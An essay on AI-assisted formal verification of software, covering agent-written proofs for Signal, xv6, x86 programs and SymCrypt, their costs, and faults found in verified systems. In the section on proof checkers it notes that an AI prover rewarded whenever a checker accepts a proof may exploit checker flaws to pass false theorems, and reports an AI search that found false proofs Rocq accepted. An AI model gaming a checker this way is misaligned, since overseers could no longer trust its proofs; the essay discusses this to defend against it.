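Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code on 10 November 2026. Its agents proved security properties of code from Signal, a messaging service whose encryption protocol is designed so that even Signal can't read people's messages. Cryptographers had studied the protocol on paper for years, but a sound protocol can still fail if a programmer implements it incorrectly.

The theorems are about a small command-line program, which DeepMind compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. The program uses libsignal, Signal's own implementation of its protocol, to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs don't cover all of libsignal and exclude key generation.

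DeepMind's agents proved four guarantees about messages:

- Confidentiality means that an attacker can't read them.
- Authenticity means that an attacker can't forge them.
- Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft.

These proofs are computational, meaning that they treat the attacker as any efficient program running on an ordinary computer and assume that the underlying cryptographic operations are hard to break. The agents also proved that the initial key exchange stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer. That proof is symbolic, so it assumes that encrypted data can be read only with the right key. Symbolic proofs are simpler, but they don't cover attacks on the mathematics of the encryption.

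The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, according to the paper's figures in EconoTimes, but Kohli and Chaudhuri's (2026) summary in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* gives "over three million". The trusted part, about 26,000 lines, contains the security specifications and the model of the processor's instructions.

Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that human experts decided what the agents should prove and that Signal's staff commented on the method. The agents then flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine more closely. The work took four weeks, but that is hard to convert into person-years without knowing how many people took part.

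DeepMind also tested its specifications by putting two previously fixed bugs back into the program. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the theorem would have been, because it shows that the specification excludes those bugs, although both were already known.

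### A kernel in 102 days

The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude to verify xv6's 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Going from the idea to the finished proof took 102 days, including building the proof framework.

xv6 was in some ways harder to verify than seL4. It was not designed for verification, it runs on eight processor cores at once, and devices can interrupt it or write to memory while it runs. The proof covers the compiled kernel, including the start-up code, the assembly code and file recovery after a power failure. The original seL4 theorem assumed a single processor and left out the start-up code.

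The main theorem describes what may appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. Proving this requires the kernel to handle memory, files and interrupts correctly, because a fault in any of them could change the output. The theorem also covers several other commands and combinations of them. It doesn't cover the output after a user has overwritten the shell program, but even then the user can't corrupt the kernel.

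The theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a system that never printed would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running xv6 and typing a command can rule this out. They didn't prove noninterference, so one process might still learn another's secrets. Their model also allows processors less reordering of memory accesses than the RISC-V standard does.

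The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also exposed a bug in the official formal description of RISC-V and another in the tool that translates this description into Lean. The models in the trusted base are themselves software and can contain bugs, and attempting a large proof is a good way to test them.

The agents wrote 1,266,274 lines of Rocq, and other tools generated 331,166 more. Counting only the agents' lines, the proof-to-code ratio is 190, ten times seL4's. But even if the two authors worked full time for all 102 days, they spent less than 0.6 person-years, compared with about 20 for seL4's proof and tools. The theorems are too different for an exact comparison, and xv6's verifiers could build on frameworks that didn't exist in 2005. Still, a more than tenfold saving in human effort seems clear.

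Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also among the most experienced people in the field, having worked on the verified file system FSCQ. They designed the overall structure of the proof and were heavily involved in choosing its intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. A team without this experience probably could not have done the same in 102 days.

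### Programs for Intel processors

Anthropic's proofs are about RISC-V programs, but most servers and many laptops use x86 processors from Intel and AMD. The x86 instruction set is much more complicated, and so is glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Leip gives the example of `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The version that glibc selects for one recent processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the version in the simpler library that Anthropic used has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V. A prover has to deal with `strcmp` even in a trivial program, because glibc calls it at startup.

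The security companies Zellic and V12 began building a model of x86 programs in Lean in mid-September 2026. By 30 October they had published a proof about a complete program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. They proved that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. The theorem allows a run to crash during glibc's start-up, but it still limits what the program can have done in that case, such as what it may have printed.

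The proof's scope is narrow. It assumes that the program runs on the exact processor in the developers' test machine and that Linux never refuses a request for memory. Like Anthropic's programs, the x86 program does one thing at a time and has its libraries built in. Zellic and V12 had experts guiding the language models and reached this point in about six weeks. Much of that time went into the formal model and the reusable parts of the proof, so proofs for further x86 programs should take less time.

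### Cryptography in Windows

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs about code in test versions of Windows, whereas the other projects verified test programs or a teaching system. SymCrypt is the cryptographic library that Windows and Microsoft's cloud services use. The finished proofs cover its Rust versions of SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and is meant to resist quantum computers.

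Public standards define both algorithms, so Microsoft didn't have to invent a specification. AI agents help translate each standard into Lean, following its structure closely enough for a reviewer to compare the two line by line. For example, part of ML-KEM transforms a list of 256 numbers using three nested loops, and the Lean version has the same loops. The Lean version can also run, so the team tests it on the standard's official examples.

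A tool called Aeneas then translates the Rust code into Lean, and agents prove that the code gives the same results as the specification. The agents don't change the Rust code, which engineers keep writing as they did before, including separate fast versions for Intel and Arm processors. Special processor instructions need their own small models, which people review carefully.

The theorems show that the code computes the right results, but not that its running time is independent of secrets. They also apply to Aeneas's translation of the Rust code, so a bug in Aeneas or in the later stages of the Rust compiler could mean that the compiled program lacks the properties proved. Anthropic, DeepMind and the xv6 team avoided that risk by working with compiled programs, which made their proofs much longer.

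Microsoft reports that agents can dramatically speed up work that used to take specialists months, but it doesn't state how many hours the proofs took. It says proof engineers now spend their time on specifications, theorem statements and guiding the agents. SymCrypt also shows how engineers might keep proofs up to date as code changes. When a programmer edits the Rust code, software regenerates the Lean version and reruns the old proofs. If one fails, either the proof needs repair, which agents can often do, or the programmer has introduced a bug.

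### Which costs remain

Computing has replaced much of the labour, but its price is harder to find than the number of lines. For a rough lower limit on the cost of Anthropic's project, suppose a line of Rocq takes 15 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, and a million tokens cost $25. Writing out 180 million lines once would then cost about $70,000. The real bill must have been much higher, because the agents also read code and error messages, reasoned about them and discarded failed attempts. If all that used a hundred times as many tokens, the project would have cost about $7 million, or $55,000 per library. The token rates and the factor of a hundred are guesses. Lim and colleagues list the token cost among the things that must come down before verification can become as routine as fuzzing.

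Models take a lot of work to build, but they can be reused. Theorem's models of RISC-V and Linux were used for all 239 programs, and Zellic's model of x86 should work for many more. Somebody still has to show that the models match the systems they describe. Anthropic's project included one attempt to do this by testing. Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. The interpreter and the standard version of Python then ran more than 1.7 million random programs, and their results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining differences were known edge cases.

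Specifications take little work when a fuzz test or public standard already exists. Otherwise, experts still have to write them, or at least review the agents' drafts.

Review may now be the slowest part. DeepMind's 26,000 trusted lines are only 0.4% of its Lean code, but they are three times the length of seL4's C code. A careful reader who managed 100 lines an hour would need six and a half weeks of full-time work to read them, longer than the whole project took. According to Kaashoek and Zeldovich, the statement of the general theorem about the xv6 kernel depends on 795 definitions that span 6,660 lines, not counting the official description of RISC-V. The kernel itself has 6,657 lines, so learning exactly what the theorem means takes as much reading as the kernel does.

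This comparison makes the proof look slightly worse than it is, because many of the definitions describe the machine, and a reader could reuse that knowledge for the next program. Agents can also help with the reading. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents noticed that the description of a processor allowed behaviour it should have ruled out, and proposed the correct repair. People still reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand after the agents had reorganised them.

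The doubters' first premise, that small programs take person-decades to prove, was true of seL4 but is no longer true in general. Their second premise, that costs rise with size, has been tested much less. Anthropic's 239 proofs are separate, so their total cost is the sum of the individual costs. Even for the largest libraries, the fuzz tests reach only a fraction of the code, and the xv6 kernel is smaller than seL4.

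Linux has about 4,700 times as many lines as xv6. If effort grows in proportion to size, verifying Linux at xv6's rate would take about 2,600 person-years, compared with the previous section's estimate of 40,000 at seL4's rate. If effort grows with the square of the size, it would still take more than 12 million person-years.

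## Faults found in verified software

People have found many faults in verified software, but mostly in code that had no proof or in assumptions the proof relied on. The doubters' third premise is that a proof covers only what someone has specified and modelled. If this is a serious weakness, verified programs should keep failing in practice, however easy proofs become to produce.

### Fetzer's argument

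The philosopher James Fetzer predicted trouble of this kind in *Program verification* (1988), an article in Communications of the ACM. He distinguished an algorithm, an abstract object, from a program running on a computer, a physical process. Reasoning alone can settle what an algorithm does, but people can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable proof of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

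Ten verification researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a 1989 letter, *Editorial Process Verification*. They said he had attacked a straw man, because nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about physical hardware. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised just that. Hoare had written in 1969 that one could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it "in any given environment".

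In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise tried to resolve the dispute between Hoare and Fetzer. He first quoted Hoare without the words about the environment, and a reader objected. Barwise answered that Fetzer is right if "environment" means the physical machine, and Hoare is right if it means a mathematical description of the machine.

Barwise considered verification a form of applied mathematics. An astronomer can prove theorems about a model of the solar system, and those theorems apply to the real planets to the extent that the model fits. Barwise thought computers were an easier case than most, since people build them and understand them fairly well. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests.

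The straw-man charge was still a little unfair. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) says the argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing completely. But John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, came close to that position in *The very idea of program verification* (1989), which gave the goal as "to eliminate testing the program on cases". The same draft lists five ways a verified program can still fail: the machine breaks, its manual is wrong, the compiler is wrong, the proof checker is faulty, or the specification isn't what the customer wanted.

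McCarthy also described a program that directs aircraft at an airport. One specification might be that it clears an aircraft to land only after its sensors report an empty runway. Whether the program meets that specification is a mathematical question. Another might be that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radios and the pilots. Proving that the second is met would require a theory of how pilots behave, and Barwise thought modelling users was far harder than modelling computers.

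What remains of the dispute is an empirical question about how well the models fit and how much damage the gaps do.

### Code around the verified part

Most of the faults were in unverified code next to the verified code. The best-known example is CompCert, the C compiler that took about 3 person-years to build and prove correct. Its theorem is that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. But in 2011 the proof did not cover the whole front end, which reads C and translates it into a simpler form.

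Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with randomly generated programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates a program, several compilers translate it, and a script compares the output of the translated versions. If one version's output differs from the rest, the compiler that produced it is probably wrong. The hard part is generating programs with only one correct result, because the C standard lists 191 kinds of behaviour that make a program meaningless.

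One function that CompCert translated wrongly consisted of a single line:

```
return -1 <= (1 && x);
```

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the function should return 1. The code CompCert produced returned 0. Treating the numbers as unsigned gives that answer, because the 32 bits that represent −1 then represent 4,294,967,295. This error and five like it were in the unverified front end. The theorem was true, but it applied to the program only after the front end had mistranslated it. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover these conversions.

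Distributed systems, in which several computers keep consistent copies of the same data even when messages get lost or a machine crashes, have a similar problem with networks and disks. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. None of the bugs were in the verified protocols. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs. They read the code and ran it with a fuzzer that reordered and repeated network messages.

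Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects a protocol to the operating system. In both Verdi and Chapar, the theorem was true but relied on a false assumption. Verdi's layer assumed that one network read would return a client's whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces could crash the server. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. An old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see the reply to a message but not the message itself.

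Two other bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's servers ignore repeated requests, which matters if the request is to add 1 to a counter. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification left this out, and that their definition of consistency did not require it. The theorem was therefore true, but weaker than many users would expect. (The last three bugs were in the verification tools.)

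The compression library lean-zip shows the same pattern in code that AI agents wrote. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In April 2026 a researcher removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and had it attack the program. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which exposed the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime described in the first section. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* also reports a fault in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs. The archive reader used the size listed in an archive without checking it, so a tiny file could make it run out of memory and stop. The standard `unzip` program compares the listed size with the real one first.

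The archive fault affects one library, but the runtime fault was in every version of Lean when the researcher wrote, and a fix was still pending. The theorem about compression remained true of the mathematical functions in Lean. It did not protect against the overflow, because Lean's proofs assume that the underlying C++ code stores data correctly.

These faults are easier to deal with than the size of the trusted base suggests. Fonseca and colleagues found all 16 bugs in interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools, which typically amount to a few hundred lines. The tests they built for the interfaces detect 13 of the 16. They didn't look for bugs in the operating system or hardware, so they don't know how many there were in those parts.

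### Models that left something out

CompCert also had a fault in its model of PowerPC processors. The model did not limit the size of a number that the hardware stores in 16 bits, so CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing −44,432, which is below the 16-bit minimum of −32,768. The proof succeeded because the instruction was legal in the model. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the program that turns instructions into their final binary form, would reject such an instruction, and it did.

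The KRACK attack of 2017 had worse consequences. It targeted WPA2, then the main standard for protecting Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a secret key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity, even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption itself is secure as long as the device never repeats a nonce, a number it should use only once with each key. WPA2 devices get their nonces from a counter.

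Mathy Vanhoef discovered that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. The device then reset its counter and reused nonces, which let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* points out that this violates none of the properties proved about the handshake, since the key remains secret. The encryption theorem also remains true, but its assumption that nonces never repeat no longer holds.

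Nobody had proved that the Wi-Fi handshake and the encryption were secure together, as Vanhoef (2017) stressed in a talk about the KRACK attack. The 2005 handshake proof was about agreeing on a key, so it did not consider what happens when a device installs the same key twice. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green still considered the proof good and important work that seemed to be correct.

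Some devices had a further fault that even a combined proof might have missed. Certain versions of the Wi-Fi software on Linux and Android installed an all-zero key, apparently because a remark in the standard suggested erasing part of the key from memory after installing it. About 31% of Android devices were vulnerable to this variant. A proof about the protocol can't reveal such a mistake unless its model includes how the software manages memory.

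A more detailed model can include the missing behaviour. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, by Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, used the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK. They say there was no formal argument that the patches worked before their analysis. The work took some effort because the standard has more than 3,000 pages and its mechanisms interact in subtle ways, but they had the advantage of knowing which attack to look for.

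Spectre and Meltdown, announced in January 2018, showed that the usual model of a processor was incomplete. Spectre, described in the first section, makes a program leak its own data through traces that the processor leaves in the cache when it executes instructions early and then discards the results. Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel processors, let an ordinary program read kernel memory.

The effect on seL4 depends on which theorem one considers:

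- Functional correctness was unaffected. It concerns the results that the processor keeps, and those were still right.
- Integrity also survived, because Spectre and Meltdown let an attacker read memory but not change it.
- The confidentiality theorem remained true, because it had always excluded most timing leaks. On an affected processor, however, programs could learn data that the policy was supposed to keep from them.

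In the simplest cache leaks that seL4's developers already knew about, a program reveals a secret only if its use of the cache depends on that secret, whether deliberately or not. Spectre is worse because it can extract data from a non-malicious program that follows the usual rules for constant-time code.

seL4 has never had a confidentiality theorem for Intel processors, so Meltdown did not contradict one. Its developers added a build option that keeps most kernel data out of reach while ordinary programs run on an affected Intel chip, but they can't fix every hardware leak in software. Heiser has argued that an operating system can close these leaks only if processor makers specify which hidden state affects timing and provide a way to clear it.

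Fetzer's argument fits Spectre and Meltdown better than any other case here. Nobody could have deduced the leak from the text of seL4, and researchers discovered it by experimenting on real chips. But verifiers can now model how processors execute instructions ahead of time and leave traces, though they can't be sure the model is otherwise complete.

### Faults in proof checkers

A fault in a proof checker is potentially the most damaging kind, because the checker could accept a false theorem. In March 2026 an AI model searched for proofs of a statement that is false by definition. It found some that Rocq accepted, but none that Lean's official checker did. Any statement follows from a falsehood, so someone with such a proof could get Rocq to accept that any program is secure.

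Existing Rocq proofs aren't necessarily wrong, because a proof of falsehood usually depends on an odd combination of features that people writing honest proofs have no reason to use. Rocq's developers have repaired such flaws before, and the usual remedy is to fix the checker and recheck the old proofs. The result for Lean is reassuring but limited, since the search may have missed a flaw.

AI provers increase the risk from flaws in the proof checker. A human expert trying to prove something true is unlikely to stumble on such a flaw, but an AI prover that makes millions of attempts, and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts one, may find it without anyone intending it to. An unreliable prover is useful only if the checker rejects its invalid proofs.

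The best defence is to check the finished proof again with a different program, which Rocq and Lean both allow. If other people wrote that second checker in another programming language, a false proof would have to exploit flaws in both checkers. A Lean checker written in Rust, for example, doesn't use Lean's C++ runtime, so it would not share a fault like the one lean-zip exposed.

How much a second proof checker helps depends on whether independent programs tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a Csmith program, which is some evidence that they don't. But they also mention an earlier experiment in which programmers working independently from the same specification made many of the same errors. Proof checkers for one system have to implement the same logic, so I expect their mistakes to be somewhat related. A second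 checker also gives no protection if the logic itself is inconsistent.

The tools around a checker can fail in simpler ways. IronFleet's build program decided whether a proof had succeeded by reading the messages that the verifier printed. If the prover crashed, the build program stopped reading before it reached the error and reported success. A separate packaging mistake made the prover crash every time it started. With both faults, the system would approve any program without a proof, even one that asserted a falsehood. Fonseca and colleagues recommend regularly giving the tools something false and confirming that they reject it.

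### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

Sometimes the fault lies in what people say has been proved. Cryspen uses formal verification to develop cryptographic software, including a Rust library called libcrux. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which now calls the company CE Labs, describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Nadim Kobeissi runs Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits, and the paper grew out of a public quarrel between the two firms.

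Some of the faults in unverified code were serious. One made libcrux give wrong results on certain platforms, which caused decryption failures in part of Signal's encryption. Another was in hpke-rs, which numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter. In release builds the counter silently wrapped around to zero and nonces repeated, which an overflow check would have prevented. Repeated nonces also made KRACK possible.

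Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered the first criticisms on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He agreed that verified libraries have bugs and said that they usually appear in unverified components. He took the blame for the platform fault, which was in code that the test machines never ran. Libcrux was still in pre-release, not all of it had proofs, and Cryspen was rewriting its documentation to make the limits clearer.

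Bhargavan's best evidence came from HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Researchers generate its 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified code, and another 1,800 lines of C connect it to particular platforms. In nine years, the team twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more often reported bugs in the connecting code, which makes up only about 1% of the library. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

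Symbolic Software disputed this the same day, in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*. It reported two errors in the specification of ML-KEM, the standard for agreeing on secret keys, and one false lemma. The simplest error was in rounding. To divide by 16 and round to the nearest whole number, one can add 8, half of 16, and then round down. The specification always added 1,664, which is the right amount for a different step that divides by 3,329. It therefore turned a compressed 0 into 104:

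| Step | Correct | Cryspen's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Start with | 0 | 0 |
| Add | 8 | 1,664 |
| Divide by 16 and round down | 0 | 104 |

The other specification error was a missing encryption step. The false lemma was that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit in a single bit.

Libcrux's Rust code did both calculations correctly, so neither specification error affected anyone using the library. A completed proof would have exposed both errors, because correct code can't match a wrong specification. According to Symbolic Software, the default build accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs, and no automated test turned on full checking. The lemma went unnoticed for the same reason. Cryspen's status table nevertheless listed the modules as proved correct.

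Bhargavan wrote that anyone changing the library must reverify all of its code first, which is hard to reconcile with this account of the build settings. But the post was written before Symbolic Software published these findings, and it doesn't mention hpke-rs.

The two sides partly mean different things by "verified code". These three errors are counterexamples to Bhargavan's claim only if the term covers code that Cryspen listed as verified but that lacked a complete, checked proof. I think Kobeissi is right that the status table was misleading, and Bhargavan is right that the errors don't show checked proofs to be unreliable. The fourth error in Kobeissi's paper, a wrong specification of multiplication in a signature scheme, is more awkward for Cryspen because some proofs about fast code for Intel processors assumed that the specification was right. Kobeissi considers those proofs unsound.

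The firms also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account and accused it of bad faith, and that Cryspen's chief executive merged the same fixes a few days later. Bhargavan's post asks reviewers to work constructively and be patient while the small team investigates. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had raised the count to sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects and also criticized the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code for proof.

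Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's libraries with a partly verified one from Amazon and found the same types of failure in both. The libraries differed in how carefully their developers documented what was proved and in whether automated tests ran the proofs. Both practices take little effort to get right. Users can't tell from a compiled library whether its proofs were checked, so the developers have to publish that information.

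### Comparison with unverified software

Judging whether verification helps requires comparing the faults in verified software with those in unverified software. The compiler tests allow the fairest comparison, since Yang and colleagues used the same tool on all eleven compilers. Over three years they reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. In CompCert they found the six front-end errors, the two PowerPC errors and a handful of crashes.

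The location of the bugs matters more than the totals, because the testers put most of their effort into GCC and LLVM. Every compiler tested except CompCert had errors in its middle section, which rearranges a program to make it faster. The testers found none in CompCert's middle section, which was verified. By early 2011, the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find an error that produced wrong code, after about six years of processor time.

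This record has limits. Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, among other things, and CompCert rearranges code less than GCC or LLVM does. Testing also improved the unverified compilers. LLVM's error rate on a million random programs fell from about 0.2% in version 1.9 to about 0.0002% in version 2.8. That drop probably overstates the improvement, because LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found. Bugs also kept turning up elsewhere. In *Toward Understanding Compiler Bugs in GCC and LLVM*, Sun, Le and colleagues examined about 50,000 from just over a decade.

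The comparison is rougher for distributed systems. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They found none in the three verified protocols. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the verified systems were research prototypes with few features, while the unverified ones had large teams and many users to report problems.

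A proof of the protocol would not cover most of the bugs in the same reports. Of the 555 bugs, 12 (about 2%) were in protocols, while 390 (70%) were in management tools and in the code that stores data on each machine.

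## Proving a small part of a large system

A proof of a protocol leaves the rest of a distributed system unproved. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proving the other parts one by one would never work. They saw no reason to think that "a big verification can be the sum of many small verifications".

Verification researchers have responded mainly by reducing how much they have to prove. They design a system so that its security depends on a small core, and then verify that core.

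### The 1979 argument

De Millo and colleagues started from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Other people read the proof, retell it in their own words, use the result and sometimes find mistakes. Proofs about programs are so long and dull, they argued, that nobody would ever read them, so nobody would have a good reason to believe them. They had several other objections:

- Real specifications are long, peculiar and always changing. The French national railway's payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates.
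- Somebody has to turn informal wishes into a formal specification, and no proof can cover that step.
- Large programs contain much more than neat algorithms. By one estimate, over half the code in a production system was for user interfaces and error messages.
- Changing one line can break a program in unpredictable ways, so a proof about one version may not carry over to the next.
- Automatic verification was out of the question. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED", and predicted that this message would never appear.

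The prediction about automation was wrong. The imaginary proof has 67 lines for each line of code, compared with 19 for seL4 and 190 for the proof that AI agents wrote for xv6. The objection about readers is now much weaker, because a proof checker examines every line, however dull.

De Millo and colleagues also thought that no community could form around such proofs, because nobody would have a use for anyone else's. But Klein and colleagues report that by 2017 a shared archive of Isabelle proofs held over 1.4 million lines. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) agree that proving things is a social activity but see no conflict between that and formal verification.

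The objections about specifications have held up better. De Millo and colleagues noted that the specification of a real system is often about as long as the system itself, as it is for xv6. And no one has found a way to prove that a formal specification matches what people wanted.

Whether proofs about separate parts of a system can be combined, and whether they still hold after the system changes, depends on how engineers build it. If any part of a program can overwrite any other, a proof about one part requires assumptions about all the others.

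### How a microkernel isolates components

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a quadcopter with two computers. The flight computer controls the motors. The mission computer receives encrypted commands by radio, passes them to the flight computer, and runs camera software on Linux. The designers divided the mission computer's software into four main components: the radio link, the cryptography, the driver for the cable to the flight computer, and a virtual machine that contains Linux.

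Suppose an attacker takes over Linux and wants to steal the encryption key or send commands to the motors. seL4 prevents this as follows:

1. When the computer starts, a program called the initialiser has access to all available memory. It creates the components and gives each one its capabilities (access tokens).
2. Each component has a page table, which lists the memory it may use. The processor looks up every address in the page table of whichever component is running.
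3. If Linux tries to read the key, the processor finds no entry for that address. It blocks the access and switches to the kernel.
4. Linux can't add the missing entry itself. Only the kernel can change page tables, and it does so only for a component with the right capability.
5. Linux can send messages to the cryptography component, because it has a capability for that channel. It has no capability for the channel to the flight computer.

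The attacker can still ruin the camera software. But the argument that only authorised commands reach the motors now depends on the kernel, the cryptography component and the way the initialiser set everything up, rather than on the millions of lines of code in Linux.

Turning this argument into a proof requires proving properties of the core, the configuration and the connections. For the kernel, the main results are the integrity and authority theorems described earlier, which hold even if every untrusted component is malicious. The cryptography component needs its own proof because it is allowed to handle keys and commands, and the kernel can't check whether it handles them properly.

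One misplaced capability in the configuration could connect Linux to the flight computer, and a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. Engineers therefore describe the components and channels in a tool called CAmkES, which generates the full list of capabilities and an Isabelle proof that they allow the same connections between components as the engineers' description. A separate proof shows that the initialiser sets up what the list specifies, but in 2018 that proof covered only a model of the initialiser, not its code.

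The connections are pieces of generated code that pack a function call, send it to another component and unpack it there. CAmkES can prove that such a call has the same effect as calling the function directly. In 2018 it could do this for only one type of connection, and the final step from these theorems to the security of the whole vehicle was still an informal argument.

### The HACMS programme

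DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach from 2012 to 2017 in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work on two aircraft: an open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. The programme also included ground vehicles.

A group of professional attackers, the Red Team, assessed each vehicle before the researchers changed it and again after each phase of the work. The team had six weeks for each assessment and access to all the source code and design documents. The rules excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct.

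In the first phase, the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code, much of it written in Ivory, a language designed to rule out memory errors. They proved that the software was memory-safe, that it ignored every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that it eventually acted on every valid command it received. These properties are much weaker than functional correctness for all 80,000 lines.

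In the second phase, the mission computers of both aircraft ran seL4. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system with no such proof. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

| Target | Attackers' starting point | Result |
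|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Remote | Took control in flight and crashed the operator's computer |
| Original helicopter | Remote | Could have crashed it or flown it anywhere |
| Quadcopter after phase 1 | Remote | Did not get in |
| Both aircraft after phase 2 | Administrator access to Linux | Could not get out of the Linux partition |
| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | Compromised some subsystems, but not safe flight |

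The last two tests are the most informative because the attackers started inside the system. In one attack, they destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, and the aircraft kept flying normally.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from proofs. The original quadcopter had almost no security, so adding authentication and rewriting it in a safer language would have stopped some of the attacks even without proofs. Nobody gave a second team the same time and money to secure the vehicles by ordinary methods. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the Red Team's failure "does not prove security".

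DARPA's *HACMS* goes further and says the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition". That is a little too strong, because the quadcopter ran Linux in a virtual machine on an ARM processor, and in 2018 the version of seL4 for such machines had a proof of functional correctness but not yet the isolation theorems.

DARPA also says that nobody has hacked the system to this day. The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many types of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained. The Red Team could make one aircraft leave its permitted area and a ground vehicle crash into obstacles. Some communications were also vulnerable, because the programme had ruled many aspects of their security out of scope. The two accounts are compatible if "hacked" means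 taking over the helicopter, but DARPA's account alone gives too favourable a picture.

### Contracts between components

Isolation stops components from interfering with each other, but they usually also have to cooperate. Compositional proof gives each component a contract, which lists what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. One proof shows that each component satisfies its contract, and another shows that the contracts together imply the desired property of the whole system.

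Suppose a ground vehicle has an obstacle detector and a brake controller:

- The detector assumes that its sensor works, and guarantees a warning at least 10 metres before any obstacle.
- The brake controller assumes that the vehicle is moving at no more than 8 metres per second and that the brakes reduce this by at least 4 metres per second every second. It guarantees that the vehicle stops within 8 metres of a warning, since 8² / (2 × 4) = 8.

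Together, the contracts imply that the vehicle stops at least 2 metres short of the obstacle. Whoever proves this doesn't need to read either program, and programmers can rewrite the detector completely as long as it still satisfies its contract.

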